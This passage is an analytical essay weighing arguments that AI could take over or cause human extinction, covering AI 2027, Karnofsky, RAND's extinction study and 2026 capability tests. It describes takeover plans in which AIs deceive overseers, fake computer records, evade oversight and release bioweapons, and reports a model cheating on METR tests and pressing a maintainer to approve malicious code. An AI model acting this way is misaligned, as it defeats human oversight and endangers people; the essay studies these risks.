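Defenders of the doom argument often say they don't have to describe how an AI would win. Anyone who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict the result without predicting a single move. Predicting the moves would require being nearly as good as the grandmaster.

The prediction is reliable because chess players have ratings. Under the usual formula, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 91%, and an 800-point lead gives 99%. The formula works without any information about openings or endgames because it is based on the results of a huge number of earlier games.

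The analogy is a good answer to people who demand an exact plan. If they refute Sable's virus, they have refuted only one plan, and a much better planner might find another that neither they nor Yudkowsky had thought of. Someone who accepts that an AI would be far better than humanity at gaining power can't dismiss the danger because one story about it fails.

But the chess analogy assumes its conclusion when a defender uses it to prove that the AI would be the better player. No AI has ever seriously tried to conquer the world, so nobody has measured how good one would be at it. The two sides in chess also start with equal armies. Intelligence can't make up for every disadvantage, and even the best chess program would lose to a careful beginner if it had only a king and the beginner had all his pieces. An AI would start without factories, soldiers or legal rights. It might acquire them, but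 the capability premise still has to establish that it could. A chess player also isn't allowed to ask for help, whereas people facing a hostile AI could use other AI systems, if they could trust them.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gives a more everyday version. The reviewer, a parent, compares plans to contain a superintelligence to small children's plans to outwit adults. A five-year-old with superglue all over his hands is amazed that anyone can tell who spilt it. Just as children don't know which clues give them away, people might not know which of their precautions a superintelligence could easily avoid. The reviewer adds that people wouldn't follow even a perfect plan, since many already run AI-written code without reading it.

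The comparison illustrates the advantage of experience, but parents also own the house, earn the money and can pick a five-year-old up. At the start, people would have those other advantages over an AI. The reviewer accepts that a true superintelligence with its own long-term goals could kill everyone, but thinks the weakest part of the book is the suggestion that a company might accidentally build one overnight.

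### Hundreds of millions of colleagues

Karnofsky tries to argue that AI is dangerous without assuming superintelligence. He briefly describes Bostrom's six cognitive superpowers, then says the danger doesn't depend on them, because AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

His numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power it might take to train a human-level AI and to run one. Training takes far more, so when the first such AI is ready, its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. According to Cold Takes, that is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, until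 there were billions of copies.

Suppose that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the amount of computation used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. These are round figures chosen for illustration, and the answer depends heavily on them. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation to match a skilled person, there would be 3.2 million copies, which is more than the number of people Walmart employs but far fewer than the human population.

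Karnofsky explains how the copies could get physical power without having bodies. They might use persuasion, money or threats to get people to rent servers and land for them, so that an AI "headquarters" would officially be human property. They might fake the records of a company's computers so that the computers seemed to be doing their jobs. If armies already used AI to run drones, the copies might be able to defend a piece of territory. Eventually they would have enough weapons and allies to deter attacks, as many small countries do.

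Karnofsky stipulates the motive, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He later calls these AIs "malicious", though his argument would work just as well if they wanted power for some other purpose. Stipulating the motive is a sensible way to test the capability premise by itself. But he also assumes that the AIs will cooperate with one another, which affects who would win. When critics say that many companies and governments would have AIs that could keep each other in check, he replies that a balance of power won't help if the AIs all side against people. That is true, but the critics deny that the AIs would all take the same side.

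Copies of one model seem more likely to cooperate with each other than models from rival companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, and they cooperated well enough to break in, but they shared a very limited goal. Staying united through years of secretly preparing for a war would be much harder, and a single copy could ruin the plan by telling a human.

Karnofsky also compares AI to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to destroy civilisation through the internet. Humans would be right to worry about them, but would have a good chance of cutting the connection unless half the economy had come to depend on it. Karnofsky expects people to make AI that important to the economy because it is profitable.

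### Robots first

In AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. Early in 2026, AI makes progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and by the end of 2027 it makes progress thousands of times as fast. AI 2027 doesn't treat this as unlimited power, because the improvements can run out. If human researchers would have run out of them after five to ten years, AIs that work a hundred times faster would run out after 18 to 37 days.

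The AIs develop long-term goals that nobody intended, and OpenBrain's staff discover that a model has been lying about research that might expose it. The discovery leaks, and the company has to choose whether to slow down when China is only a few months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside researchers and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. The committee gains power over everyone else and mostly uses it well.

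In the other ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AI does well in tests, and the American government gives it a large role in the armed forces and in policymaking. The AI argues for this role, using the race with China as an excuse, but AI Futures Project says persuading people isn't difficult because they already wanted to do it. The government has robots built as fast as possible to compete with China. Once there are enough, the AI kills everyone with biological weapons. In the closing passage, which Bmann Consulting reprints, this happens in mid-2030, after factories and solar panels have spread across the prairies and icecaps. Drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines.

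So this AI doesn't have to escape or steal anything to get its factories. It waits until robots can replace people, which solves the problem that holds Sable back. The scenario still grants the AI great skill at planning and persuasion, enough to discredit its opponents and keep the government on its side. But a merely useful AI might get most of what this one does, since governments and companies don't need superhuman persuasion to buy useful things.

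People might still intervene earlier. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander notes that the AIs master hacking before biological weapons. He expects their hacking ability to alarm governments so much that some system of regulation may exist by the time the AIs master biological weapons. Whether such rules would survive a race with China is a political question, and AI 2027's two endings show that its authors weren't sure of the answer.

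### Marking the forecast

*AI 2027* makes dated predictions, so people can check them against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the quantities they had forecast was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

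| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of software repairs by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | Reached by October |
| A lead of 3–9 months for the leading company | 0–2 months |

Some scores depend on what the predictions are measured against. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The group also predicted that no chatbot would shock people as Sydney had without a user prompting it, and it admits that Grok's praise of Hitler may count against that prediction.

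By August 2026 the forecast looked more accurate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace. But they had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, when progress had been slow, so some of the improvement may come from the new method. They judged their section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", mostly wrong, because China apparently hadn't merged its AI projects into one. They also doubted that real companies were as secure as the forecast had imagined OpenBrain would be. The biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

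When one company leads by many months, its AI has time to become much more powerful than any other. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Veld (2026) therefore wrote a new version of the scenario in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. In a race this close, several superhuman AIs with different goals might check each other or make a deal that leaves people out.

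These results make it unfair to call the whole of *AI 2027* a stipulation. It predicted what would happen and when, and it was roughly right about the direction, though events have moved somewhat more slowly than forecast. The forecasters graded their own predictions, which gives readers less reason to trust the grades, but they published their misses as well as their successes.

But the successes are all in the early part of the story, so they aren't much evidence for the later part. No prediction checked so far tests whether an AI would deceive a government, run a robot economy or survive a war. AI Futures Project itself says that its forecast up to 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. It also says that the improvement from a research engineer's ability to a superintelligence's could be about five times slower or faster than in the story.

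### Giving power away

In the first half of Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like", companies and governments use AI to improve whatever they can measure. No AI escapes, and there is no secret laboratory. A police chief who wants less crime can prevent burglaries or discourage people from reporting them, and both lower the reported crime rate. As AI gets better at improving such figures, they become a worse measure of what people care about. People notice that something is wrong, but the economy has become too complicated for them to understand, and each institution does well by its own measures.

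In the second half of the post, some AI systems learn in training that gaining influence helps them succeed, and they behave well in order to gain it. Then a war, a natural disaster or some other shock makes many of them fail or turn on people at once, and so much depends on them that people can't recover. Karnofsky cites the post as a more detailed version of his own scenario, though the post's scenario doesn't require AIs to form one army in advance.

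"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a scenario in which AI doesn't even need to want influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films need audiences. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to serve people. Anyone who refused to use AI would lose out to competitors who used it. Nobody would have to plan the result, and an AI that always obeyed its owner could contribute to it.

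These accounts are the least vulnerable to the charge of assuming unlimited power, because in them people give AI its power. They also make malice irrelevant. But they don't explain why people who could see their influence slipping away wouldn't use what they had left to stop it. Voters would still have votes, and shareholders would still own the companies. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a vote's power depends on the institutions that count it and enforce the result, and that AI might be running those institutions by then.

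Oil-dependent states give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's labour or taxes. Norway shares the money widely and remains a democracy, while several other oil states have rulers who can largely ignore the public. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. Few countries have had to rebuild democracy after their government stopped needing the public, so Norway's example is more encouraging if people act early.

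Humans could also lose power without dying. Alexander suggests in his Astral Codex Ten review that humanity might fade into the background as kings and nobles did, though some of those kings were executed while others kept their palaces.

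## Studies of whether an AI could cause human extinction

Stories of AI takeover usually give little detail about how the AI would kill the last few people. In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone. The study didn't cover whether an AI would try to. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

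Vermeer and colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. One convincing scenario would disprove this, so they looked for one in nuclear war, engineered diseases and changes to the climate. This method can't show how likely extinction is, and Vermeer doubts that the usual forecasts, often between 0 and 10% by 2100, are much use to policymakers. But the method produces a list of things a superintelligence would have to do to cause extinction, in place of the claim that it would find a way.

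### Three routes to extinction

RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all the farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Such a war would be catastrophic, but Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive.

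This conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. The Debrief quotes a panellist, Dr Geist, who agrees about present weapons but thinks a country could build an arsenal that would plausibly cause extinction "if it really wanted to". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and that a vastly larger industrial base could multiply it again. People might build those weapons in an arms race, and an AI would then only have to set them off.

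Disease worried the team more. A plague that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, a plague would have to spare one person in two million. Vermeer thinks that engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone they reached, but that reaching everyone would be difficult because some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. He sounds more confident about this route in his article than the team does in the report, where it couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out.

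Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to hide that much manufacturing from international monitors, which would be very difficult.

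The climate route may have refuted the team's hypothesis, because it gave somebody a way to kill everyone, but the team did not find that an AI would make much difference. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls the route "a true extinction threat" but adds that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

### What an AI would need

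RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes. It would need to aim for extinction and to control the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or missile launchers. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding its actions. It would also need to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still have to find survivors after power stations had lost their staff.

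The last requirement is why Sable and the AI in *AI 2027* wait for robots. In the report's disease scenario, an AI that attacked too early would almost certainly lose the infrastructure it runs on. Even an AI that hated people and didn't mind being destroyed would have this problem, since it would want to survive long enough to finish killing them.

RAND's list doesn't include superintelligence. By its standard, an AI of ordinary human ability that controlled enough robots and factories would be more dangerous than a brilliant one that controlled none. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* had already argued in 2020 that AI systems could conceivably cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. Great intelligence might still be the easiest way to get the robots and factories, but RAND's list doesn't establish that.

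Extinction also looks less difficult to cause if the routes are combined. The report notes that a capable attacker might use several methods together, so no single method would have to reach everybody. Survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to later ones, including natural disasters.

### Would it have to want everyone dead?

Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident", and the report likewise says that extinction by these routes isn't plausible unless somebody deliberately seeks it. If that is right, an AI that merely gave no weight to human welfare wouldn't kill everyone with missiles, germs or gases, so the reply that the AI "neither hates you nor loves you" doesn't explain extinction by any route RAND examined.

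The AI would need an aim, but the aim wouldn't have to be malicious. It might want people gone because they could switch it off, which would be instrumental harm. That reason gets weaker as people die, because a few thousand hungry survivors on remote islands would be little threat to a machine with its own power stations and guards. If it thought they had a one-in-a-million chance of ever stopping it, hunting them down would be worthwhile only if the hunt used less than a millionth of what it stood to lose. A machine with a modest goal might not bother, while one that hoped to use the whole galaxy would have so much to lose that the hunt would be worthwhile. A malicious machine would have a reason to kill the survivors even if they posed no threat.

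RAND's finding also depends partly on which routes the team chose. Missiles and engineered germs are weapons, so it isn't surprising that they would have to be used deliberately. The climate is a better test, because people are already warming it without meaning any harm. RAND says geoengineering on the necessary scale couldn't be unintentional because the work would have to be hidden from human observers, but this assumes the observers could stop it. If people had already lost control, an AI could release the same gases in factory waste without hiding anything or caring about the effects.

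An indifferent system could still kill everyone by taking the land, energy and materials that people depend on. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) cites the precedent of colonial powers that destroyed indigenous peoples "often not even out of malice, but indifference", because those peoples were inconvenient and could be brushed aside. The colonial powers could do this because they were already much stronger.

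Rough arithmetic shows how much industry it would take to produce the waste heat at the end of Sable's story. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or roughly 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre. An AI's industry would need almost a hundred times as much energy as humanity uses now just to match that warming, which people would probably survive. Energy use would reach that level in about 150 years if it grew by 3% a year, or in less than seven if robot factories doubled it every year. Solar power would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

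If the factories spread over farmland, people would probably starve before the heat killed them. In either case, the AI would already need an economy that ran without human workers, and people would have to be unable to stop that economy from growing. An indifferent AI could cause extinction without meeting the first of RAND's four requirements, the aim of extinction, but only if it had much more physical power than the other three require.

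### A sceptic and a worried reader improve a story

RAND tested its scenarios against estimates of physical effects, while Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, tests one by considering objections to it. He begins with a doomsday cult member who asks a superintelligence to design a deadly, fast-spreading virus and help release it. Nielsen doesn't expect the story to convince anyone, but he wants to show how it changes when a sceptic objects and a worried reader replies.

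The sceptic first says that developers will train the AI to refuse. The worried reader answers that armies, open-source groups and people who want an AI without limits will make different decisions about what it may reveal, and that safeguards on openly available models are cheap to remove. The sceptic then says that such a virus may be impossible. Nielsen admits that nobody knows, but says that each of its properties occurs separately in known viruses and that biologists are getting better at combining them. The sceptic also asks what an AI adds to the published literature. The reply is that much of an outstanding scientist's work is combining scattered knowledge.

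The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to end the world, although the sceptic also doubts that anyone really does. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific expertise, and its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. Police raiding the cult found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people in theory, but its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that a superintelligence would supply the competence such groups have lacked. The sceptic can cite the same figures as evidence that a group with a weapon may kill far fewer people than the weapon theoretically could.

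Nielsen says the "best skeptical response" is that society has other defences. Suppliers can screen orders for genetic material, governments can control laboratory equipment, police can watch dangerous groups, and the defenders will have superintelligent help too. He agrees that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions and will keep working in the short term, but he worries that a discovery could come too suddenly for institutions to adapt. Experts can fail to foresee such discoveries, as when Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

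By this point the two sides disagree mainly about whether defences can improve as fast as the means of attack, and much less about viruses. Nielsen's definition of a superintelligence also includes some ability to act in the physical world, so it partly assumes that the machine can help with the release. A machine with only cognitive abilities could advise the cultist but might still need someone with a laboratory to do the physical work.

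The cultist in this story is malicious and the machine has no motive of its own, so the story meets RAND's first requirement without a misaligned AI. The cultist would have trouble meeting the last requirement, however, because he and his friends would probably be dead or in hiding before anyone reached the isolated communities. Nielsen argues more broadly that such machines would be dangerous because of the power they would confer, whoever used it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Those outcomes are very different, since killing 90% would leave 800 million people alive.

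### Extinction, loss of control and mass death

Nielsen deliberately uses one term for everything from hundreds of millions of deaths to extinction, because the arguments overlap. But an AI would need different capabilities to cause different outcomes in that range.

| Outcome | What the AI would need | Would it have to want people dead? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | One successful attack, one terrible accident, or a human attacker to help | No |
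| Permanent loss of human control | Enough strength to defeat resistance, or institutions that people hand over and can't take back | No |
| Extinction | A way to kill even isolated survivors, and machines that run without people | Yes by RAND's routes, but not if its industry made the Earth uninhabitable |

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such dangers, based its main criticism of RAND on this difference. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, published the month after the report, it points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

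The Rotterdam example makes conquest look easier than it was. The figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting, and the bombing worked because a powerful army had already invaded and could credibly threaten other cities. The surrender wasn't permanent either, since Allied armies drove the Germans out within five years. An AI that took over the whole world would leave no outside army to rescue people, but it would first have to defeat everybody. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people have permanently lost any realistic way to regain their influence. Their paper, from October 2026, doesn't estimate how likely extinction is.

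Still, the Observatory's criticism is valid against anyone who takes RAND's result as general reassurance. Most of the obstacles RAND found depend on people still being able to resist, hide or cut off the power. After a secure AI takeover, most of these obstacles would disappear, and human survival would depend largely on the AI's goals.

The Observatory's other main complaint, that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, is weaker. Three failures can't prove that no method would work, but a commenter under the post asked the Observatory for a counterexample and said it was unfair to switch the argument from extinction to loss of control. The reply described what an AI could do once it had control, such as ordering some people to kill others, but didn't explain how it would get control.

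The Observatory also argues that RAND's disease scenario relies too heavily on capable robots, because an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work. This is plausible for the first attack but less so for finding the last survivors, because the AI would then need people willing to help cause human extinction.

An AI could take control without meeting all of RAND's requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, according to Axios, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list doesn't include a wish to kill everyone or the ability to run a world without people.

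## Measured abilities of current systems

AI systems already have some of the abilities that takeover scenarios give them, though they are much better at some than at others. No test has shown any model to be close to outdoing the rest of civilisation combined, which is Bostrom's standard for a superpower. Most tests use a far lower standard, comparing a model with one skilled person or a small group, but they can show which of the six abilities Bostrom lists are improving and how quickly.

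### Hacking

AISI builds imitation company networks and tells models to attack them. One, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones". By May a newer version of the model had doubled its success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second network that includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment.

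Both networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made a much bolder claim, rating GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", a level the company had never given a model before. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

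OpenAI's evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so the company wrote a new test with 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials with experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI was judging its own product, and a company may like to advertise its model's skill. But the rating also obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it did so.

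Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from an outside test on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI tested the model.

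| Results published | Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
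| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The way the models solved Zero Energy impressed AISI as much as their score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took nearly 43 hours and cost $429.

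The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and one of the usual Windows defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But many real networks are less secure than this one. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

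### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again.

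Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. The best performers from a persuasion tournament shifted them by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

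Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters still lost by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

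The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI answered almost at once with 294. This is relevant to Aaronson's argument with Pinker about whether a faster Einstein would achieve much more than the real one. In a text conversation, thinking and writing faster helps a great deal, because the speaker doesn't have to wait for an experiment or a factory.

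A shift of a few points could decide a close election if one side had thousands of such conversations at once, but it is far from mind control. The experiments also measured opinions right after the conversation, and people can agree with a policy without giving anything up. The last experiment measured real donations to Save the Children, and the AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. But a takeover plan would require people to do much more than donate. Someone might have to break the law or betray an employer, and keep it secret for months. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to approve malicious code refused.

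### Strategy and long tasks

Strategy in Bostrom's sense includes overcoming opponents, which no standard test measures. The closest measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task a model can handle alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

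By early 2026 the best models had become too good for METR's tasks, which METR said couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. AISI had a similar problem. Only six of its hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

When a test has few hard tasks left, small decisions about the analysis also matter more. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Cheating made horizons even harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

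In November METR published new results with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as evidence about how far AI can speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 2,000-hour working year is fifty times as long as a 40-hour week, or between five and six doublings, so models would be able to finish year-long tasks in about 20 months if the trend continued.

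The same update included tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results fit the way developers train models, since reinforcement learning is much harder to use when no program can mark the result, as in deciding which research project is worth starting.

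Ramez Naam, whose story about the chip factory Pinker borrowed, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is wider than that, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than the benchmarks suggest. At a success rate of 80%, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to test designers' preference for tidy problems that a computer can mark.

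Naam is probably right about the size of the gap today, and the results on METR's judgement tasks support this. His evidence about growth is weaker, because four months is a short period and employees who see a model improve may start giving it harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, anyone planning a takeover would face many decisions that no program can grade, and making those decisions badly can waste any amount of skill at other tasks.

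Models seem to be getting better at planning in unfamiliar surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by putting them in small puzzle worlds without explaining the rules. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used about half as many actions per level as people did. It used special software that OpenAI's rivals couldn't use, and scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. ARC Prize, which runs the test, points out that these worlds are closed and deterministic, so the same action always has the same effect. The reactions of governments and rival companies are much harder to predict.

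### Research

AI has advanced most clearly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of original problems that can take a professional mathematician weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the score as perfect, while Epoch's own figure was 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. These problems all have known answers, so a high score shows great skill at solving problems but is weaker evidence of skill at choosing which ones to work on.

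Biology is a much harder test because it involves physical work with liquids and living cells. On AISI's written biology questions, experts with a doctorate or similar experience score 38%, and the best models now do far better. AISI says this knowledge is far from enough to help in a laboratory as a researcher with a doctorate could, although models have also improved at writing procedures and working out why an experiment failed.

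In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of people using AI's advice in a laboratory. They found no significant gain on their main measure. The result matters because the trial tested the whole chain from advice to experiment, while a written exam tests only the first part. It is good evidence against the claim that the models of 2025 could already turn a novice into a virologist, although a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that AI had no effect. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what the models of late 2026 would do.

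So far the evidence supports Pinker's view that the need for real-world experiments holds research back. A mathematical proof only has to be checked, while a biology experiment has to wait for cells to grow and can be delayed by human mistakes such as spills.

### Self-improvement

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The figure for August was 26%, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the company used its own models to produce the ratings. Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

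In November METR reached a different conclusion after a detailed investigation at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI systems' own work on AI research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop this from continuing. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report that matters most for predicting an intelligence explosion.

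Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without human researchers) less than a year away. He also mentions that the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times when the data include recent unreleased models. Relying on public models can therefore be misleading, since a company's best system may be one that nobody outside the company has tested.

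But a doubling of speed is much less than an explosion. If AI did half of a company's research instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, the company would work exactly twice as fast. To go faster, it would have to give AI some of the work people do. The models' failure to design a useful test for METR suggests that this work requires a good deal of judgement, which is what they are worst at. One increase in speed also can't show that progress will keep accelerating, even if METR measured it correctly.

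Still, this ability would matter more than the others if it kept growing, because an AI could use it to acquire them. Outsiders also have less evidence about it than about any of the others. The September index came from Anthropic itself, and the November report was heavily redacted.

### Economic output

To earn money, a model must finish work that somebody will pay for. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test with long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Each task had an eight-hour time limit. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, Claude Opus 5.5 came first but completed only 12% of the tasks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, where an agent had to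 find what it needed among thousands of files.

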